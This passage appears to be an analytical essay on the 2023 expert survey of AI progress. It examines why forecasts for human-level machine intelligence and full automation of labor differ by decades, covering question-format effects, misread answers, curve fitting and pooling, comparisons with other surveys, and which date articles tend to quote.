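Adamczewski lists the average answers to the 2023 fixed-years questions before any curve fitting. The average chance of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, which makes *s* at least 22%. At the longest horizons, the averages were 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50. FAOL can't be likelier within 40 years than within 50, so *s* is at least 30%. The true share is probably higher, because few people would call HLMI certain and FAOL impossible by the same date. If people who contradict themselves typically gave answers 50 points apart, *s* would be about 60%.

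A fitted curve can break the rule even when the answers behind it don't, and using the raw answers avoids this problem. Sampling error is also too small to matter. With roughly 840 answers on HLMI and 390 on FAOL in this format, the standard error of the difference is at most about three percentage points.

These answers contradict each other only if respondents took the two questions to be about the same event under the same assumptions. Even then, a respondent might not hold both beliefs at once. They might say 2047 when asked about tasks and 2116 when asked about jobs because each question brings different things to mind. If they saw the questions side by side, they might well notice the conflict and change one of the dates, but we can't tell from the survey which one.

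### One question, two formats

Grace and colleagues compared the two formats of the HLMI question, which describe the same event, and found cleaner evidence that researchers' answers depend on how they are asked. In 2023, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years among people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

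Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar effect in a 2019 survey. They report that waits were 57% shorter in the fixed-probabilities format, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a log scale, so the waits were about 43% shorter. The effect would not have been statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, but the 2023 survey found it again with many more people.

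The median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, show both this effect and the gap between HLMI and FAOL:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

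The median forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20 years in one question format and 40 in the other. But respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than HLMI in both formats, so the choice of format can't explain the gap between them.

Still, the format effect weakens the case that the gap reflects something particular about tasks and jobs. Changing only which number people fill in doubles the predicted wait for HLMI, while asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadruples it, from 24 years to 93. Researchers' views about dates this far off seem loose enough that their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

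### Misread questions

Some respondents plainly misunderstood what they were being asked. The 206 people whose probabilities fell over time gave nearly three such answers each, which looks more like a repeated misreading than a slip of the keyboard. (Another passage in the same paper puts them at 196.)

Grace and colleagues found that some people who gave falling probabilities on one question gave probabilities that added up to 100% on another. These people had probably divided 100% among separate periods, instead of giving the chance that the event would have happened by each date. An answer of 50%, 30% and 20% makes sense if it means 50% in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 20% in the thirty after that. The analysts removed another 117 answers, from 67 people, for this reason.

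The same misreading is harder to catch when the numbers rise. Someone who divides 100% into 20%, 30% and 50% is certain that AI will reach the milestone within 50 years, but the answer would be recorded as only a 50% chance. It would stay in the data unless that person also gave falling numbers elsewhere. Mistakes like this make fixed-years forecasts later than respondents intended, so they may explain part of the format effect. They probably explain little of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since the median answers for FAOL were 0%, 2% and 10%, which add up to far less than 100%.

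### What the curve fitting adds

The exact date of 2116 depends a good deal on how the analysts processed the answers. In the fixed-years format, at least 15% of the FAOL group gave a 0% chance even at 50 years. Any curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits that answer, whether it starts climbing in year 60 or year 6,000. The software fits one of these curves, but the respondent's answer doesn't indicate which one is right.

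Choices like this matter more for FAOL because its average curve is flatter. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843, while HLMI reached those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. The published 50% year for FAOL is 2116, so even rerunning the same method moved it by six years. Between 20% and 50%, the FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year, so a small change in a few people's curves can shift the 50% year by a decade.

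People who answered "never" had little effect on the published forecast, even though their answers were entered as 100 million years. The average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. One "never" among about 390 answers adds roughly 256,000 years to that average, so about three people must have given this answer. The published forecast averages probabilities instead of years, so three such answers lower the forecast probability by less than one percentage point. Grace and colleagues also found that the choice of 100 million made no difference to their results.

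The gamma curves can also make forecasts too early. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that the event has a real chance of never happening. If a respondent gives FAOL a 50% chance within 80 years but says the probability will never reach 90%, the fitted curve will still pass 90% at some date.

Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve can't match all three of a person's answers, it often fits two closely and the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way. This happens because the curves are fitted by squared error, which counts a five-point miss the same near 50% as near 99%, even though a miss near 99% changes the odds much more.

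Adamczewski tried a rule that penalizes such errors more heavily, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the aggregate forecasts much. In the raw answers, before any curve was fitted, the median respondent who was given fixed probabilities put FAOL 70 years away. Together, these results suggest that the long delay comes from the answers themselves, though the precise year depends on the processing.

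### Averaging people who disagree

In Adamczewski's histograms for 2080 and 2100, the fitted FAOL probabilities cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few near 50%. The answers near 100% fit quite well with HLMI in the middle of the century, while the group near 0% thinks full automation very unlikely before 2100. Any researchers who do contradict themselves are probably mostly in the group near 0%, although some of its members would also have given late dates for HLMI.

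Another way to combine such forecasts is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%. Changing the lower forecast to 0.1% reduces this to 1.0%, while the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and Adamczewski couldn't use this method without arbitrary limits because so many fitted curves come out at 0% or 100%.

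Adamczewski instead used the median probability for each year, though with very low confidence that this improves on the average. The median curve is steeper, starting below the average and later rising above it, because a few optimists or skeptics shift the median less. When HLMI and FAOL are kept separate, their median curves reach 50% in years close to the published ones, so the gap remains.

Adamczewski's most important choice was to pool the two questions with equal weight. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of automating "all tasks or occupations" by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual forecasts vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048.

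One argument for pooling is that readers will remember one date whatever the analysts do, and publishing two lets them pick the one they like. Another is that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, so it would be odd not to combine two wordings of what may be the same question. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the report as an improvement on the earlier analysis.

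The questions may not be about the same event, which is a reason not to pool the answers. If respondents thought of a task as something much narrower than a job, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't correspond to any particular event. There is also no strong reason to weight the questions equally, and different weights would give a different year. Pooling may be sensible for a headline figure, but it can't help decide whether researchers are inconsistent, because it averages away the difference between their answers.

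### Forecasting from past progress

Respondents' projections for their own research areas provide a check that doesn't depend on the words "task" and "occupation". The median projection was 19 years, far closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast. Grace and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if most respondents' areas reached human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole.

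This comparison is limited because the projected 19 years may be too long, for two reasons. First, the projections assume steady progress, but 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half was faster. Second, the formula in the paper divides the years someone has worked in an area by the fraction of the distance covered, which gives the total time counted from when they started. Someone who has seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years gets 5/0.25 = 20 years, but only 15 of those remain. If the published figure uses this formula as printed, it overstates the wait.

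The larger problem is that the median area's date doesn't show when the last area will reach human level. Half the areas could get there within 19 years while a few took a century, and full automation might have to wait for those few. But some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and AI could do every job without every method succeeding. The projections therefore make the HLMI date look more natural, but they don't rule out the FAOL date.

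### Asking the same people

Other surveys have asked the same people about both jobs and human-level AI. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news site. Respondents judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, then estimated when HLMI would arrive. The survey used the older definition of HLMI that AI Impacts had tightened, which covers only most human professions.

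People who gave later dates for HLMI generally judged fewer occupations to be at risk, so their answers were at least consistent in direction. This is a weak test, and some of the pattern may come from the non-experts, who were more optimistic on both questions.

In Walsh's survey, the median AI researcher gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, and the median robotics expert by 2065. Respondents had just considered 70 occupations, and the survey's definition of HLMI referred to professions instead of tasks. Yet their dates are close to the HLMI date in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and more than 70 years before its FAOL date. So thinking about jobs is not enough by itself to make researchers put human-level AI in the next century. They probably do so when they have to think about every job, including the hardest, whereas Walsh asked only about most jobs.

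Zhang and colleagues also used an easier definition. They asked their main group when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The group's forecast reached 50% in 2060. The 2016 survey had used a stricter definition that covered every task, and when Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed its answers in the same way, they got 2058. If people who read "every task" had been thinking of the hardest ones, dropping up to a tenth of the tasks should have made the forecast considerably earlier.

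Another result from the same study, however, suggests that researchers may notice the difference between "most" and "all". Zhang and colleagues gave the strict definition to 49 people who had taken the 2016 survey, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2076, sixteen years later than the main group's. But the date is unreliable with so few people, and the same 49 had forecast 2062 three years earlier.

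Each person in Zhang and colleagues' main group also forecast when AI would reach three task milestones. The study found no statistically significant correlation between these forecasts and the same people's HLMI forecasts. That isn't a contradiction, since someone can expect AI to write a bestseller soon and still think other work will take a century. But it fits the earlier evidence that researchers don't work out their HLMI forecasts from particular tasks. With an average of only 36.5 forecasts per milestone, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation.

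More recent surveys have not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey that asked one panel about both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and near-term progress on a benchmark that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The answers could show whether people who expect fast progress on tasks also expect AGI early, but neither question is about automating every occupation.

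*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, another 2026 study, deals more directly with jobs. Experts considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They expected the share of US adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop. Evidently experts can imagine very capable machines with most adults still in the labor force. But these forecasts don't explain the gap, because they are about what employers and workers will do, while FAOL is about what machines could do.

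### Which date people quote

Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey for HLMI or FAOL usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

The same preference appears outside academic work. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* has the HLMI date in its headline. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, introduces the survey with the same date. It describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, although the survey required both.

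A reasonable argument for preferring the HLMI date is that it fits with other forecasts. Grace and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and from several groups and individuals who study AI timelines. Those forecasts had median dates between 2039 and 2060, a range that includes the HLMI date, while the FAOL date is later than all of them. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't mean a date is right, and a reader who sees only 2047 won't learn that a similar question produced an answer 69 years later.

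Critics of the survey see the gap as a sign that researchers haven't thought much about the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which gives this view some support. Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, but reply that AI researchers know the technology well and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

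That defense works for errors that differ from person to person, which tend to cancel out, but not for a question that pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. The surveys are more reliable for comparing answers to the same question over time, since any effect of the wording should be similar each year. The HLMI forecast fell between 2022 and 2023 even if we use only the question format that produced the later forecast in 2023. That format gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.
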